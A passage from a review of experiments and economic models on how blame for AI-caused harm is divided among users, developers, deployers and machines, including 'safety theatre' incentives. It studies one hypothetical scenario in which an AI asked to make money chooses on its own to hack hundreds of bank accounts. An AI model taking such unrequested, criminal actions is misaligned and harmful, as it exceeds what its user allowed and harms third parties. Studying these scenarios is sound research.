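Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a responsible human to face the consequences. They think that if nobody becomes ill, people have less need to do so and blame the robot as freely as they would a person. Another possibility is that blame is meant to teach, as Martin and Cushman argue punishment is, and that people direct it at the robot when luck prevents harm but at the human behind it when harm occurs.

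In both explanations, blame moves from the robot to a person or an organisation. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because participants rated only Jarvis, not the farming company that used the robot or the robot's manufacturer. This matters for developers' incentives, because lower blame for a robot could mean more blame for its developer, more for its deployer or less blame overall. In the medical experiments, where participants rated all the parties, the hospital's blame increased most, but the AI system's increased too.

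Stuart and Kneer also point out a risk in using blame as feedback to train AI systems. If people blame a robot less when it causes more harm, the robot could learn to prefer situations where it knowingly takes greater risks.

Their result conflicts with the swerving experiments, in which people blamed the machine more than the human after harm. The type of task may explain the conflict. Avoiding a child takes fast reactions, which people expect of a machine, while choosing a fertiliser is a management decision. The parties that participants could blame also differed. The farm story names a company that uses the robot. In the swerving experiments, participants could blame the driver, the autonomous system and outside parties such as pedestrians, but were not asked separately about the carmaker. Anyone who blamed the carmaker could express this only by blaming the system.

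### Credit for successes

An AI system may also get more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, wrote stories about a driver with an AI assistant that warns by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, from −100 to 100.

When the assistant was active, participants rated it 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for a crash (d = 1.64). The driver's rating differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. After a crash, participants held the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but when the car avoided a crash, they held the two about equally responsible.

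Some of this difference is fair, because an assistant that gives a warning has done its job, and whether the car crashes then depends on the driver. Longin and colleagues also ran the crash and the avoided crash as separate stages, so they did not randomly assign people to the two outcomes. Still, the difference is very large, and it suggests that a company selling such an assistant could improve its reputation when accidents are avoided, while drivers take most of the blame for crashes.

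Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about decisions that a human and an AI system had made together. They varied whether the result was good or bad, and whether participants judged it as the person involved or as an observer. Overall, participants tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI system than to the human.

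### Whether people judge humans by intentions and machines by outcomes

César Hidalgo and colleagues have proposed, as a general rule for such results, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If the rule is right, a bad outcome should increase blame more for a machine than for a human, and knowledge and intent should matter less in judging the machine. The rule concerns whoever carried out the action, so it does not directly predict how people judge the company that built the machine.

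The swerving experiments support the part about outcomes, since an accident increased blame more for the autonomous system than for the human driver. The fertiliser experiment contradicts it, since a bad outcome increased blame for a human who had not known about the pollution and, if anything, reduced blame for the robot. Knowledge was by far the strongest influence on blame (η² of 0.219). Its effect did not differ significantly between humans, companies and robots, although the difference was close to significant (p = 0.058).

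The factory experiments also contradict the idea that a machine's intentions hardly matter. Participants blamed the robot much more when it acted intentionally, both after the death (4.35 compared with 2.93) and after the minor injury (4.30 compared with 2.00). They blamed it almost equally for an intentional killing and an intentional cut to the finger. However, the stories had no human attacker for comparison, and they stated the robot's intention outright. After a real accident, people would have to guess whether a system had anything like an intention.

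Merz and Terrucha's *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (2026) tested the rule with a "trembling hand" game, which Cushman and colleagues introduced in 2009. In the original game, one player chooses between dice that make a fair or an unfair division of money more likely, and the roll decides the division. A player who means to be fair can therefore produce an unfair result. Another player then decides whether to punish the first. Merz and Terrucha compared human and AI decision-makers.

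In their preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on outcomes. Intentions had only a marginal effect, and only when the decision-maker was human. When the outcome was unintended, it made no significant difference whether a human or an AI had made the decision. This fits the claim about machines but not the claim about humans, whom participants also punished mainly for outcomes. However, the game measured punishment rather than blame, and in the flood and speeding experiments punishment depended more on outcomes than blame did. Outcomes might therefore have mattered less if the game had measured blame.

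The experiments do not support the rule in general. The rule fits some reactions to driving accidents, where people expect a machine to perform well, but fails when the story makes the machine's knowledge or goals clear.

Most of these stories are about cars, robots and hospital software, but research on newer kinds of AI failure has begun. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments on how people judge causality and blame when AI systems are involved in harm. The cases range from misuse to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The experiments focus on which link in a chain of causes people hold responsible.

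The table lists the experiments that compare outcomes. Because the designs and scales differ, the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Design | Harm levels | Party judged | Effect of the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | 206 people, each saw all outcomes | Near miss, property damage, minor injury | Human driver or autonomous system | Much more blame (η² = 0.396), with a larger increase for the system |
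| Zhang and colleagues, second experiment | 200 people, each saw both outcomes | Near miss, injury | Human driver or autonomous system | Larger increase in blame for the system |
| Pöllänen and colleagues | 396 people, each saw one outcome | Pedestrian unhurt, pedestrian dead | Driver or user, pedestrian, vehicle, manufacturer, government | No overall change, slightly more blame for the government |
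| Lima and colleagues | 406 and 538 people, each saw one outcome | Patient treated, patient dead | AI system, developer, hospital | More blame for all, most for the hospital (d of about 0.5 to 0.6) |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba | Separate groups of 276 and 186 people | Minor injury, death | Robot, developers, company using the robot | About one point more blame out of 7 for each party after a malfunction |
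| Stuart and Kneer | 513 people, each saw one outcome | Nobody ill, many people ill | Human, company or robot | More blame for a human or company that did not know of the risk, weak evidence of less blame for the robot |
| Longin and colleagues | 746 people, each saw one outcome | Crash avoided, crash | Driver, AI assistant | Assistant 86 points less responsible on a 200-point scale, driver almost unchanged |
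| Merz and Terrucha | Online game | Fair division, unfair division | Human or AI decision-maker | More punishment, with intentions mattering little |

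## Experiments on how blame is divided among user, developer and machine

The severity of the harm affects how much blame people assign, but a company's costs also depend on whom they blame. Some researchers have therefore held the harm constant and varied who was involved, how much control each party had, or which rules people had to follow when assigning fault.

Many of these experiments bear on an idea that Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* retells one of Elish's cases. In 2009, a faulty device caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to disconnect.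 The pilots then made a series of errors, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Air France knew about the fault and was already replacing the device on other aircraft, but the public and the official report mostly blamed the pilots.

That case can't show whether the blame was unfair, because the pilots did make fatal errors. In an experiment, researchers can keep the error the same and change only who makes it.

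### Human and machine drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, wrote stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver, who steers, and a backup driver, who should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blameworthiness and causal role in the death on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

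In some stories only one driver made a mistake. For example, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. Among 786 participants, the driver who made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the other driver. Whether the driver who made the mistake was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, so both were at fault. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine because participants blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a human. Machines scored 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when steering with a human backup, and 53 when backing up a human. In another experiment, a fully automated car scored 76, while machines that made the same mistake but shared control scored 60 and 49.

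The gap was much smaller in later experiments. When 375 people read about the crash in what looked like a newspaper article, the human scored about 11 points higher. When the polling company YouGov repeated this with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points, though still statistically significant, and 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more.

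Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers to improve cars with shared control, and that national safety rules may be needed to make up for it. They note that, before the 1960s, American carmakers were largely free of liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on drivers. But a difference of 2.6 points is weak support for their prediction about juries. Participants in the representative sample still gave the machine about 66 points of blame out of 100, and an American jury has since found Tesla partly at fault for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot.

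Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Each of the 198 participants read six stories about crashes, either all with human drivers or all with machine drivers. A larger experiment with 317 people gave the same result overall but was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

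The two sets of results are compatible because participants made different comparisons. Participants in Franklin and colleagues' research judged one driver, human or machine, against what they expected of such a driver. Those in Awad and colleagues' research judged a human and a machine that had both made mistakes in the same crash, so they could blame one less because the other had also failed. A machine can therefore receive more blame than a human for the same mistake when each acts alone, but less when both make mistakes in the same crash.

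A fully automated car received a blame score of 76 for a mistake, but only 60 for the same mistake when a human was supposed to be watching. A carmaker could therefore lower the blame for a faulty system by adding a human backup, even if the backup prevents few crashes.

The comparison does not explain every result. In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story, participants also judged only one agent, and they blamed a robot less than a human or a company after people became ill. It is also unclear why people are harsher on machines that drive alone. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people expect machines to react faster, but Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought a machine was more likely than a human to make a mistake. They suspect that people hold machines to a higher standard even when they think machines drive worse. However, they asked about expectations only after participants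 had read several stories about crashes, which could have changed the answers.

Franklin and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the situation. A drunk person who jumps into the road is harder for a human to handle, while a machine may struggle when it must cross the central line illegally to pass a stopped vehicle. In the larger experiment, participants blamed drivers less in complex situations (about 47 points out of 100) than in simple ones (73). They blamed machines more than humans in both the complex and the unfamiliar situations, although one might expect people to forgive each driver for the situations it finds hard.

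### Drivers who take over too late

Shared control is riskiest when the machine suddenly hands the task back. People who only supervise a machine pay less attention, trust it too much and lose practice. According to research reviewed by the legal scholar Avery, distracted drivers need more than five seconds to regain proper control of a car, and some studies found times as long as 40 seconds. Avery tested whether people eligible for jury service make allowances for these difficulties.

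Thirty participants read 16 accident reports in which an AI had handed control of a car to its human driver before a crash. The reports varied in how often the driver normally took over, how difficult the situation was and how much time passed before the crash. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault. The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28.

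To check whether participants simply found it odd to blame software, Avery asked another group of 30 to choose between the driver and the AI's developers, and a third group to choose between the driver and the company that created the AI. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, respectively. Another 35 people answered questions about cause, blame and legal liability, and the results were about the same for all three.

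Some of this blame is reasonable, because in some of the reports the driver had been back in control for half an hour or more when the crash happened. Participants also had to choose between the driver and the company on the scale, so their answers show that they considered the driver more at fault, but not whether they thought the company bore no blame at all. With about 30 people in each group, the averages are only rough.

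Avery's other experiment is a better test because it compares advice from a machine with advice from a human. In the story, an adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The judge agrees, the defendant cannot pay and spends a long time in jail, and the charges are later dropped. The adviser was an AI for 65 participants and a human expert for another 65. Participants blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI. On the same kind of scale, where 0 meant the judge was at fault and 100 the adviser, the average was 37.6 for the AI and 46.8 for the human.

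Avery attributes this to moral capacity, the ability to make moral decisions. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and parties with higher ratings received more blame. This is only a correlation. Another possible explanation is that people think a judge has a stronger duty to check a machine's recommendation than a human expert's.

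Another online experiment, with 250 participants, shows more directly that people do not adjust blame to a driver's ability to avoid a crash. In its scenario, a partially automated car drives well for a long time, then suddenly asks its driver to take over, and the driver fails to prevent a crash. Some drivers had been alert, while others had been using the car's entertainment system or their minds had wandered. Participants understood that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not hold them less responsible for that reason or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. Overall, they rated the driver about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer on a 100-point scale. Drivers whose minds had wandered unintentionally received about as much blame as those who had chosen to use the entertainment system.

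Many participants explained that the driver had accepted the job of supervising by using such a car, or that the manual said what to do. But a company can write that manual, and it can have the car hand over control at the last moment, which leaves the driver formally in charge even if few people could prevent the crash. If drivers usually can't respond in time, the handoff is close to safety theatre, because it moves blame to the driver while barely lowering the risk. These experiments can't show whether companies design handoffs for this purpose.

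Informing people about handoffs may help. In a final experiment with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that handoffs put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. In the bail case, the average was 49, close to equal fault, for people given this information and again about 38 for the others. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the information given to participants stated plainly that handoffs set people up for failure. In a real trial, the company's lawyers could call experts to dispute that.

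### Adding the developer

With a chatbot or an agent, the user often does not supervise each step, and the developer's decisions are easier to see. Carro and Lagnado studied this with a story in which Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". Without being told to, the AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. In another version, Brown tells the AI to break into the accounts.

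Some participants read the story with information about the developer, and others read it without. In the version where Brown had only asked for money, the information was that the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. In the version where Brown had ordered the hack, it was that the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but had released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

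| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| Same request, developer failed to test adequately | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| Same order, developer knew of the risk | 88 | 49 | 78 |

When Brown had only asked for money, adding a developer to the story lowered participants' blame of him from 49.7 to 36.4 (p = 0.044) but did not significantly change their blame of the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

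The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The AI's blame rating also fell, by about 5 points compared with 13 for the user, and the difference between these drops was not significant. The stories differed in other ways too. In the version with the developer, Brown leaves the AI alone while he goes shopping, although the developer expects users to supervise it continuously. Leaving it unsupervised should have increased his blame, so the developer's presence may have reduced it by more than 13 points. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning participants at random. The group that read about the developer was almost nine years older on average, and differences like this may have affected the ratings.

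In a further experiment that also casts doubt on the conclusion, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. This added no person or company to the story, but Brown's blame fell even further, to 28.2. People seem to blame the user less when they can see more causes, whether or not the new cause is human. This suggests that a company's description of its system could influence how people divide the blame.

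These results do not fit the moral crumple zone well. Brown was the nearest human, and the developer said he should have been supervising the AI, but he received less than half as much blame as the developer. The results may differ from those of the driving stories because drivers know that they must watch the road, whereas few people think a vague request for money obliges someone to watch a computer for crimes. The AI also chose a crime that Brown had not asked for, rather than making an error he was supposed to catch.

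The developer got about as much blame for releasing a system it knew to be risky (78) as for failing to test it properly (82). If the public does not distinguish between the two, blame gives developers little reason to look for risks they don't intend to fix. Participants did consider the harm more foreseeable for the developer that had run the tests (81 compared with 62), which could count against it in a negligence case. The two stories also differ in what Brown asked for, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing.

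### Who broke a rule

People may look for whoever broke a rule or failed in a duty and treat that party as the main cause of the harm, which would explain many of these results. Avery describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later there are no pens left when the receptionist needs one. People say that the professor caused the problem.

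The same pattern appears with machines. When one of two drivers made a mistake, Awad and colleagues' participants blamed whichever driver had made it, human or machine. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer heavily for skipping tests or ignoring their results, and blamed the user much less for a harmless request than for an order to commit a crime. Intention also matters. In Carro and Lagnado's initial experiment, 18 per cent of participants' explanations for their ratings mentioned a broken norm and 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight.

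Even when an agent breaks the rules, blame still depends on whether it is a human or an AI. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI told Brown to hack the accounts and Brown did it. He received 87 points of blame for carrying out the order, compared with 47 for an AI that carried out the same order from him. When the instruction was only to make money and the recipient chose to hack, a human received 94 points and an AI 74. In both cases people blamed the human more, but they still blamed the AI a good deal.

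This suggests that how much people blame developers will depend on which duties the public thinks developers have. The duty to test a system before release seems clear enough for people to blame a company that neglects it. Outsiders have more trouble naming the duty a company breaks when it designs a handoff that leaves a driver too little time to take over.

### When jurors cannot blame the machine

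Because an AI system is not a legal person, jurors who think it is partly to blame must either assign its share of the blame to someone else or ignore that share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and observed what they did with the AI's share.

Participants first learned what counts as legally relevant fault. Someone is at fault if they took less than reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if such harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

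- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer pleading for help, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI's warning to see a doctor, follows its diet and also fasts on a friend's advice.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reveals long excerpts to other users.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and the AI deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

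Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In every case, one company had both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment cannot show how people would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

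After the researchers removed answers that failed an attention check, 69 of 190 participants (36 per cent) had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants gave it some fault in about a quarter of all judgments. They did so more often in the cases of the leaked novel (40 per cent) and the deleted records (37 per cent), where the company's product had contributed to the harm, than in the kidnapping (16 per cent) and diet (10 per cent) cases. Participants who thought AI systems were more capable of planning or feeling were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

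Participants' explanations show two different ideas of what an AI system is. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the records and did not blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 per cent in the same case but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors who shared the first participant's view would assign the company little fault of its own.

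### How blame leaks

In the case of the leaked novel, three participants each began by assigning 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. To decide whether any of the AI's 15 per cent leaked, Nguyen and colleagues use two standards for where it should have gone.

By the absolute standard, the deployer should take all of the AI's share and end up with 55 per cent, while the victim stays at 10 and the user at 35. By the proportional standard, everyone's share should grow by the same factor until the total is 100 again. If the AI had a per cent of the fault, a party that began with s per cent should end up with

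100 × s / (100 − a).

The deployer's new share is therefore 40/85, or about 47 per cent. The victim's is about 12 per cent and the user's about 41 per cent.

| Division of fault (per cent) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute standard, and one participant's final answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional standard, and another participant's final answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
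| The remaining participant's final answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant who followed the proportional standard let 8 points leak by the absolute standard, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user, but none by the proportional standard. The participant in the last row let 25 points leak by the absolute standard and about 17 by the proportional standard, and assigned the deployer less fault than before although there was more fault to assign.

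By the absolute standard, blame leaked in 71 (73 per cent) of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional standard, it leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). That calculation leaves out two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to enlarge. Nguyen and colleagues ignored changes of up to 1 percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

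The right standard depends on how the law classifies the AI. Employers are liable for all of an employee's fault, and manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products, so treating the AI as either an employee or a product supports the absolute standard. American courts and statutes commonly use the proportional method when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. But that wrongdoer is usually independent of the others, whereas the company in these cases built and released the AI, so the absolute standard seems to fit better.

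The 27 per cent figure is better evidence of people's opinions, however, because it counts only those who became more lenient towards the deployer relative to the others, and leaves out anyone who enlarged every share equally. Even this figure may include people who had second thoughts, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Most participants never blamed the AI, so leakage affected about 18 per cent of all judgments by the absolute standard and 7 per cent by the proportional one.

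### What the company gains

Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. A deployer that absorbs the AI's whole share pays $55,000. It pays $47,000 if jurors instead enlarge all the shares equally, and $30,000 if they decide as in the last row of the table, so the company saves $8,000 or $25,000. The victim then has to collect more from the user, who often has less money, and cannot recover the part of the loss that matches their own share of the fault.

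Legal thresholds can make a small shift of blame away from a deployer worth more to it. Under one rule that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault can be made to pay the other defendants' shares as well. On a $100,000 claim where the victim is 10 per cent at fault, a deployer with 55 per cent of the fault could owe $90,000, while one with 47 per cent would owe only $47,000. If the user has no money, that 8-point shift saves the deployer $43,000. Under the strictest version of another rule, contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing, so shifting even one point to a previously blameless victim would end the claim.

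Some victims already receive a large share of the blame. Once the AI was off the list of parties to blame, participants assigned an average of about 41 per cent of the fault to the owner of the deleted records, who had shared a server with a neighbour and ignored two emails recommending backups. Critics could likewise argue that the hospital in the invented case was partly at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This rule lets a victim collect full compensation from any defendant who is at fault, so the victim would still be paid if blame shifted to a user without money. It would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 24 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI. It could also be expensive for small companies with a minor share of the fault.

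In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money and divided the fault again. Few crossed a legal threshold, which suggests that jurors who know the rule would seldom invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. It happened in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 per cent) where participants had learned a rule with a threshold, and in 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) where they had not. Nine of the ten changes favoured the victim. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the novel would be safe, although this was not in the story.

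Across all the rules combined, knowing about a threshold made a result in the victim's favour 3.9 percentage points more likely. For the 51 per cent rule alone, the estimated increase was 6.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 15. The experiment suggests that widespread manipulation is unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

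Real juries may also divide fault differently. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, they decided alone, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. In court, the victim's lawyer would argue that the company was responsible for whatever the AI did, and the company's lawyer would point to the user's instructions and the victim's missing backups. Nguyen and colleagues also note research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of injured people. If jurors in AI cases do the same, they may shift less blame to users than the participants did, but still shift some to victims.

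## Economic models of what blame rewards

The experiments show how people assign blame after a failure, but developers decide how much to spend on safety beforehand. Economic models predict what a company would choose if it knew how others would blame it. Most treat blame as an amount of money, which can represent damages, fines or lost customers, and assume the company picks the option with the lowest expected cost. These models can show whether ordinary cost-cutting leads to safety theatre, but not how large the costs are in practice.

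### Why paying for results can work

Charging a company for bad luck can give it exactly the right incentive, even though it seems unfair. Figures in this section without a source are invented. Suppose an accident would cause $100m of harm, and a developer can lower the chance of it as follows:

| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
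| Nothing | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| $1m | 6% | $6m | $7m |
| $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m |
| $3m | 3.5% | $3.5m | $6.5m |

A developer that must pay for any harm it causes will spend $2m on safety, which is also the choice with the lowest total cost to society. Nobody else has to inspect its work or know the odds. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general form. If x is the level of care, p(x) the chance of an accident and ℓ the loss, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. At that point, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

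Two developers may each spend $2m on safety, yet only one has the accident and pays $100m. Both faced the same 4 per cent chance of an accident when they decided how much to spend, so the penalty influenced both. The same is true of severity. In the deleted hospital folder case, if one wrong deletion in 100 does damage and the developer pays the full $5m for it, it already has the right incentive and doesn't need a separate penalty for near misses.

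Economists do not see the severity effect as a defect, because in their models blame has to rise in full proportion to the harm. In the factory stories, punishment rose much less than that.

Holding a developer liable for outcomes works only if the developer knows how likely harm is, pays for all of it, and can lower the payment only by reducing the harm.

### Negligence and misremembered odds

Under negligence, a court also has to judge how careful the developer was. The Hand formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), treats a defendant as negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Kamin and Rachlinski note that legal treatises and jury instructions have adopted the formula. For P, a court has to use the probability that the defendant should have known at the time.

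Suppose a $3m precaution would remove a 2 per cent chance of $100m in harm. The expected harm is $2m, so the developer may reasonably skip the precaution. A juror who knows the accident happened and thinks the chance was 5 per cent will calculate an expected harm of $5m and find the developer negligent.

This verdict is wrong, but it may not change what developers do. A developer that foresees it can pay $3m for the precaution or accept a 2 per cent chance of paying $100m, which costs $2m on average. It will skip the precaution and pay damages when it loses in court. Hindsight bias has turned negligence into strict liability, under which the developer also makes the right choice.

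The result is different if a precaution only reduces the risk. In the table above, raising spending from $2m to $3m lowers the expected harm by $0.5m, so the third million costs more than it saves. But jurors who recall every probability as two and a half times its true size would think it prevented $1.25m of harm, and would call a developer that spent only $2m careless. That developer would face $4m in expected damages on top of its spending. If it spends $3m, it owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it spends the third million.

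This is the overspending that Peters feared. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that standard deterrence theory assumes courts' errors are random. If courts consistently overestimate the odds of an accident, companies will spend more on precautions than the risks justify. But the extra million still lowers the chance of an accident from 4 to 3.5 per cent. Hindsight bias alone therefore leads companies to reduce risk by the right amount or too much, but not to engage in safety theatre.

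### A hidden project and a visible one

Safety theatre becomes profitable when a company can reduce blame without reducing harm. Suppose a developer's AI agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $100m accident without further measures, and the developer can choose between two projects that cost $4m each.

Project A is a rewrite of the code that handles file paths. It cuts the chance of an accident to 4 per cent, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has done it. Project B is a published safety framework with an annual report. It cuts the chance to only 9.5 per cent, but it makes the developer look careful, so the developer pays $40m after an accident instead of $100m.

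If the developer does nothing, its expected cost is 10 per cent of $100m, or $10m. Project A costs $4m plus 4 per cent of $100m, a total of $8m. Project B costs $4m plus 9.5 per cent of $40m, a total of $7.8m. The developer picks B, which saves it $0.2m compared with A but costs society $5.5m more, because an accident still causes $100m of harm whatever the developer pays.

If blame always equals harm, project B costs the developer $13.5m and the developer picks project A. The table also includes the option of doing both projects, assuming the chance of an accident is then 4 per cent and B still cuts blame by 60 per cent.

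| Situation | Neither | Hidden project A | Visible project B | Both | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cuts blame by 60 per cent | $10m | $8m | $7.8m | $9.6m | B |
| Blame always equals harm | $10m | $8m | $13.5m | $12m | A |
| Developer bears only half the blame, and B cuts that by 60 per cent | $5m | $6m | $5.9m | $8.8m | Neither |
| Accident twice as harmful, and B cuts blame by 60 per cent | $20m | $12m | $11.6m | $11.2m | Both |

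In the top row, project B, which is theatre, also removes the developer's financial incentive to pay for project A, the real fix. Once the developer has B, an accident costs it only $40m, so A would save it about $2.2m but cost $4m.

With these figures, however, severe enough blame would lead a developer to reduce risk as well as invest in theatre. The developer does nothing if an accident would cost it less than about $65m in blame, buys only the visible project between $65m and $182m, and does both above $182m. This result depends on B cutting blame by a fixed percentage. If B instead held the developer's bill at $40m however bad the accident was, the developer would never add A.

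The choice also reverses if outsiders can see slightly more. If a court could verify that the developer had done A and therefore cut the developer's bill from $100m to below $95m, A would be cheaper than B. Real safety work needs a much smaller reduction than safety theatre to be worthwhile, because it also leaves the developer with fewer accidents to pay for.

The crucial figure is the 60 per cent discount, which the model simply assumes. There is some support for a discount, but its size is unknown. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. The paper sees this as a reason for AI developers to document their safety work openly, which holds if the documents describe real work. But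 it also reports that Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster allowed people to overlook uncomfortable safety problems while formal compliance continued, which is closer to project B.

The law also limits the discount. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat owner at fault for not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. Following industry custom is therefore not a complete defence if a cheap precaution was available.

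### Rewarding the work that people can see

Projects A and B illustrate a general problem in the economics of incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. Their best-known example is that teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creativity.

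In a simplified version that leaves out risk and measurement error, the best reward for one unit of measurable work is

r = v − k × h,

where v is the value of that unit, h is the value of a unit of hidden work, and k is how much hidden work the employee gives up to do one more unit of the measurable kind. If a unit of visible safety work prevents $1 of harm, a hidden unit prevents $3, and each visible unit displaces half a hidden one, r is 1 − 1.5, or −$0.50. It would be better to discourage the visible work than to reward it. If visible work displaces nothing, k is zero and rewarding it does no harm.

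It is unclear how large k is for an AI developer. Unlike a teacher with limited hours, a large company can hire more people, but experienced safety researchers, computing time and the weeks before a release are all scarce. With projects A and B, the visible project crowds out the hidden one even without such limits, because it reduces the blame that the hidden project could have prevented.

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) applies a similar idea to elected governments. A government can spend on defences against a particular kind of attack, which voters can see, or on general measures such as intelligence work, which they cannot. The general measures are often more useful, because terrorists can switch to a kind of attack the government has not guarded against. But voters can reward only what they see, so a government that wants re-election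 spends more on visible defences than is best for security. This happens even though the voters in the model respond sensibly to the little information they have.

The government's hidden work corresponds to project A, and attackers adapt similarly in both settings. When a developer blocks the exact prompt behind last month's scandal, the fix is visible, but people who misuse the system try another prompt. Accidents, such as the wrongly deleted folder, involve no attacker who adapts, so the model fits them less well than it fits misuse.

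Pressure for results can reduce security. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* formally models a government, a minority community and a voter who all want to prevent terrorism and have the same information. If the voter cares more about prevention, the government does more of what it directly controls, the community cooperates less, and security may fall. An AI developer may face a similar problem if it responds to blame with controls that drive away the users and outside researchers who report faults in its systems.

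### When hindsight bias helps

Hindsight bias in the people who evaluate decisions does not always make those decisions worse. Schuett and Wagner (2011), in *Hindsight-biased evaluation of political decision makers*, model politicians who differ in how much they know about which policy is best. To look well informed, politicians who know little sometimes choose a policy that goes against the public information and is likely to fail, because well-informed politicians occasionally go against it too.

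A simple version with invented numbers shows how hindsight bias can stop them. Half of all politicians know which of two policies will work. The others know only the public forecast, which gives policy X a 60 per cent chance of working and policy Y a 40 per cent chance. Voters expect uninformed politicians to follow the forecast.

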